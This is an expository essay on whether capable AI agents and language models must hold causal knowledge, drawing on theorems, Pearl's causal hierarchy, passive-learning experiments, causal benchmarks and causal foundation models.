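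*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a bet to extract these probabilities. Before starting, the agent bets on whether an action will succeed at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. Suppose a robot's grip succeeds 30% of the time and n is 100. A competent robot bets on "more than k" when k is well below 30 and on "at most k" when k is well above it. The value of k at which its bet changes therefore shows the success rate.

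In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the error in an estimated probability P is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is now its maximum failure rate compared with an optimal agent. For P = 0.3 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 if the agent is optimal and 0.092 if δ is 0.5. So an agent that can pursue long goals must have fairly accurate knowledge, even if it often fails. But an agent that only cares about the next step need not know the probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices may reveal nothing about them.

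They tested the idea in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Transition probabilities are a form of causal knowledge, since they describe the effects of the agent's own actions. But they don't generally show how variables that change together affect each other. An agent might know that flipping a switch lights a lamp and warms the room without knowing whether the lamp produces the heat. It could then light or warm that room on request, but couldn't predict what would happen after someone fitted a bulb that gives off no heat. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing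 new goals in an old one. Success on a wide range of tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will cope with distribution shift.

Nayebi reaches similar conclusions from weaker assumptions. The agent needs low regret only on average, it may choose at random, and it need not see the whole state of the environment. When it sees only part of the state, the results establish what its memory must distinguish but do not recover the environment's underlying probabilities. He also shows that this kind of argument has limits. An agent could know the effect of every action on recovery rates without knowing how a drug affects individual patients. If the recovery rate is 50% both with and without the drug, the drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. The theorems also do not show that an agent must learn distinctions that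 its tasks never test.

### Why this does not settle how to train

All these theorems assume an agent that is already competent. They hold however the agent was trained, so they give no reason to prefer causal methods to ordinary large-scale training. Richens and Everitt point out that training across many environments rewards causal knowledge, but that this reward is not enough to produce it if the data don't determine the causal model.

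In one example, a classifier predicts a label that causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Unlimited data from one environment determine the joint distribution of features and labels, but the same data could have arisen if the features caused the label. The right response to an intervention differs between the two cases, so a method that guarantees low regret under interventions on both the features and the label must have identified the causal direction. Unlabeled features from new environments could reveal that direction, because changing a cause alters the distribution of its effects.

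Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, including Schölkopf, argue in *Position* (2026) that models need causal reasoning at any scale when they have to satisfy several requirements at once, such as fairness, robustness and accuracy. On their view, large models differ from smaller ones only in how the causal assumptions enter. An engineer might write down a causal graph, or add training examples in which "he" becomes "she" and the right answer stays the same. If causal assumptions can enter through the data, the disagreement narrows to whether the data used in large-scale training already contain enough of them.

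### What observation can't determine

Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three layers: association (what seeing one thing tells us about another), intervention (what would happen if we did something), and counterfactuals (what would have happened if we had acted differently). *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that information from one layer almost never determines the answers to all the questions in a higher one.

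Even with only two variables, the same data can fit different causal explanations. Suppose someone exercises on half of all days and sleeps well on half, and on 80% of days either both happen or neither does. At least three explanations fit these records exactly: exercise improves sleep, good sleep makes exercise more likely, or calm days make both more likely. In the third, exercise and good sleep each happen on about 89% of calm days and 11% of other days.

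| Explanation | Chance of good sleep on days with exercise | Chance of good sleep if made to exercise | Chance of exercise if made to sleep well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise improves sleep | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Good sleep leads to exercise | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Calm days lead to both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

A million more days of records would confirm the first column but provide no information about the other two. A larger network or more computing power would not help either, because the records do not contain the missing information.

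"Almost never" here means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related result, that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is negligible in a topological sense.

The theorem still allows causal inference from observations combined with assumptions. Nancy Cartwright summarizes the need for causal assumptions as "no causes in, no causes out". Invariant causal prediction, for example, assumes that the label's mechanism is the same in every environment. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves use partial knowledge of the causal graph to infer the effects of interventions from observations.

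Pearl has used the hierarchy to argue that machine learning systems can't reason about actions or experiments. He writes that a system that only optimizes some property of the observed data remains at the first layer, whatever the property. The argument is sound for a model trained only on records like the ones above, but internet text is a different kind of data.

### Passive training on other people's experiments

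Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the results of an experiment are still interventional data when someone else reads about them. If an article reports that researchers randomly assigned some people to exercise, and that 80% of them slept well compared with 20% of the others, this supports the first row of the table over the other two. Scientific papers contain many such reports, and so do accounts of everyday tasks, such as a programmer changing a line of code to see whether a bug disappears. A language model trained passively on this text gets information about interventions without making any itself.

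Lampinen and colleagues also asked whether a passive learner could learn to experiment. They built simulated systems of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. An expert program intervened on each variable in turn, then chose the best intervention for maximizing a particular variable. They trained a network to imitate the expert's recorded actions, and the network never acted for itself during training.

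In the training episodes, D never had any effect on E. In the test episodes, the best way to raise E was to change D or a variable that affected E through D. The network had to discover this by experimenting and then use what it found. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. In another test with ten variables, the network received a cue about which five were relevant. It learned to experiment on only those five, even for combinations that did not appear in training.

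Lampinen and colleagues tested how networks handle spurious correlations in a task that required picking the odd one out from a group of objects. In training, the correct object was unique in color, shape and texture all at once, so the data did not show which feature mattered. The researchers also trained some networks to predict short explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. When the features later pointed to different objects, those networks usually chose the object that was unique in the feature they had been trained to explain. No invariance penalty could have extracted this information from the objects and rewards alone, because the three features always agreed during training.

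These results depend on what the passive data contain. The expert intervened on every relevant variable, and the network saw everything the expert saw. Records of other people's actions are often less informative. If doctors give a treatment mainly to patients who look frail, and the records don't mention frailty, a learner may conclude that the treatment does harm. The simulated graphs were small and had no cycles. Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that act during training to learn more robust causal strategies than purely passive agents.

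*Causality in the human niche* (2025) likewise argues that acting on the world can make causal learning much simpler, and that this is how people learn. A person who wants to know whether exercise improves their sleep can exercise on days chosen by a coin toss. An AI agent can run similar experiments on anything it controls, such as a program it is debugging, but it usually can't assign treatments to hospital patients. We should therefore expect agents to gain causal knowledge fastest where experiments are easy to run.

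### Are language models causal parrots?

A common objection is that language models only repeat causal statements from their training text. Matej Zečević and colleagues called such models "causal parrots" in the title of a 2023 paper. Lampinen and colleagues quote an earlier version of the objection, that these models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" and so can't be expected to generalize.

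In reply, they gave a text version of the odd-one-out task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. The model had to choose experiments to find out whether color, shape or texture determined the right answer. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of these features, but the model could solve new cases in which the third determined the answer, so it was not just copying the relation in the examples. However, it succeeded only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Chinchilla is far behind the models of 2026, so the fact that it needed this help is mainly of historical interest.

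Some evidence also comes from studying a network's internals. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study of a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered it, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is hard to explain as recitation. But Othello is a favorable case, because the moves determine the board and the training data list every move.

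A model that only repeats causal claims from its training text could still be useful under distribution shift if those claims are true and cover the new situation. A more serious worry is that a model may output a correct causal claim but make predictions that don't reflect it. Almost any language model can generate an explanation that standing on grass does not make an animal a cow. Yet MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, which contain language models, were less accurate on animals against unhelpful backgrounds. Causal knowledge in one part of a system therefore need not affect predictions made elsewhere in it.

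### Testing models on unfamiliar systems

A model can answer questions about familiar causes, such as whether smoking leads to cancer, from memory, so correct answers aren't good evidence of reasoning. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that language models already had state-of-the-art accuracy on causal reasoning benchmarks, but researchers disagreed about whether this was genuine causal reasoning. Those scores are now out of date, but the problem remains. Giving a model only correlations between unnamed variables avoids it, but then the correct answer is often that the data are insufficient to determine what causes what, as with exercise and sleep.

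A more informative test lets the model experiment on a system it has never seen. *ACED-Bench* (2026) does this with hidden causal networks of 10 to 30 variables. The agent has only four turns, so it must choose its experiments carefully. In ten of the 70 main tasks, it must list all the causes or all the effects of a variable. In the other 60, it must make a decision, such as finding a safe action or noticing that a question rests on a false premise. A decision counts as correct if its actual effect in the hidden network meets the stated goal.

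*ACED-Bench* also has 50 simpler questions that specify which comparison to make. If a model answers these but fails the main tasks, it can interpret causal evidence but can't work out which evidence it needs. A baseline that guesses without any data shows what score background knowledge and luck can achieve. These features suit a test of the parrot objection, because memorized facts can't reveal the structure of a newly generated network.

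*CivWorldBench* (2026) tests recent language models in simulated worlds where competing players manage cities, taxes, research and defenses. The models act as advisers that predict how the world will develop, and another agent uses their advice. Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol scored lower than the open-weight model Kimi at forecasting from associations. But they did best at predicting the direction of an intervention's effects and at inferring other players' beliefs, and their advice brought larger estimated gains.

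In one case, the agent treated a conditional risk of losing cities as certain. Opus corrected this and advised spending the remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another case, Sol recommended a tax increase to pay for defenses against an attack that never came, and the agent's research suffered. Across a set of comparisons, adding the advisers' plans to the agent's own plans, including those it had already reviewed, improved the selected plan by 2.36 points.

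These results suggest that predicting associations and predicting the effects of actions are different skills in practice as well as in theory. They also suggest that some 2026 models have useful knowledge of interventions, although nobody trained them with an invariance penalty. The results don't show where that knowledge came from. It might come from text about similar games, from acting during training, or from reasoning about the rules. Since belief inference and intervention prediction were strongest in the same two models, the comparison can't separate their contributions to the better advice.

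### Causal foundation models

Another line of work uses large-scale pretraining to estimate causal effects directly. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe networks that take in a whole dataset and output the estimated effect of a treatment, with no further training. Developers pretrain such a network on simulations:

1. Choose a family of causal models, and draw one at random.
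2. Generate a dataset from it, such as the characteristics, treatments and outcomes of imaginary patients.
3. Intervene in the simulation to find the true effect of the treatment.
4. Train the network to predict that effect from the dataset.
5. Repeat with a great many other causal models.

Stith and colleagues report that these networks are much faster than traditional methods and often more accurate. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several standard causal inference settings, including some with hidden confounders. The resulting networks were competitive with methods trained specifically for each task.

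Does the network learn causal structure, or does the simulator supply it? Suppose half of a hospital's patients are at high risk, and doctors give an intensive treatment to 80% of these patients but only 20% of the others. Recovery rates are as follows:

| Patients | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 50% | 30% |
| Low risk | 90% | 70% |
| All patients, as recorded | 58% | 62% |

The treatment raises the chance of recovery by 20 points in both groups, but treated patients recover less often overall because most of them were at high risk. If the dataset records each patient's risk, a well-trained network should compare patients at the same risk level and estimate an effect of +20 points. Nobody has to program this adjustment, so in that sense the network has learned something about causal inference.

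The result is different if the dataset leaves out risk. If none of the simulations had hidden confounders, the network should estimate that the treatment lowers recovery by 4 points, and data from more patients would only narrow the uncertainty around that estimate. If many of the simulations had strong hidden confounders, the network should give a wide range of possible effects. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the developers' choice of simulations.

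The causal hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect this. Stith and colleagues list the assumptions that usually make an effect identifiable. The most important is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. We can't test this assumption from the data. Causal foundation models therefore show that a network can learn to do causal inference, but not that scale removes the need for causal assumptions. A language model's training text may supply such assumptions too, but nobody chose them, and they are much harder to inspect.

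#### Interventions missing from the simulations

A simulator may also leave out the interventions that users ask about. *Unveiling Prior-data Fitted Networks on Causal Effect Estimation*, a paper submitted to ICML 2026, counts how many there are. With D variables that can each take d values, an intervention can set each variable to any of its values or leave it alone, which gives (1 + d)^D possibilities. If all of them matter equally and training covers N, the uncovered share is

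1 − N/(1 + d)^D

Twenty yes-or-no variables have about 3.5 billion possible interventions, so a million training interventions would cover only 0.03% of them. The paper proves that this incomplete coverage causes a lasting bias in the estimates if the missing interventions differ enough from the ones in training.

The paper overstates its result by presenting the formula as a lower bound for any weighting of the interventions. If 99% of questions concerned a single treatment, training on that treatment alone would leave only 1% uncovered. The more basic weakness is that the analysis represents what the network has learned as a finite list of distributions. A causal model with 20 variables has only 20 mechanisms, and these determine the results of all 3.5 billion interventions. A network that had learned to infer the mechanisms and recombine them could handle interventions it had never seen.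 The number of interventions is therefore a serious problem for networks that match new cases to old ones, but much less so for networks that have learned a modular causal model.

The paper proposes fine-tuning the network on the intervention of interest, or on a set of interventions chosen to cover the possibilities well. It proves that fine-tuning on one intervention gives accurate estimates for others with similar results, and reports that both approaches work on simulated and real data. But fine-tuning requires samples from the interventions, so someone must either run the experiments or rely on a simulator to reproduce them accurately.
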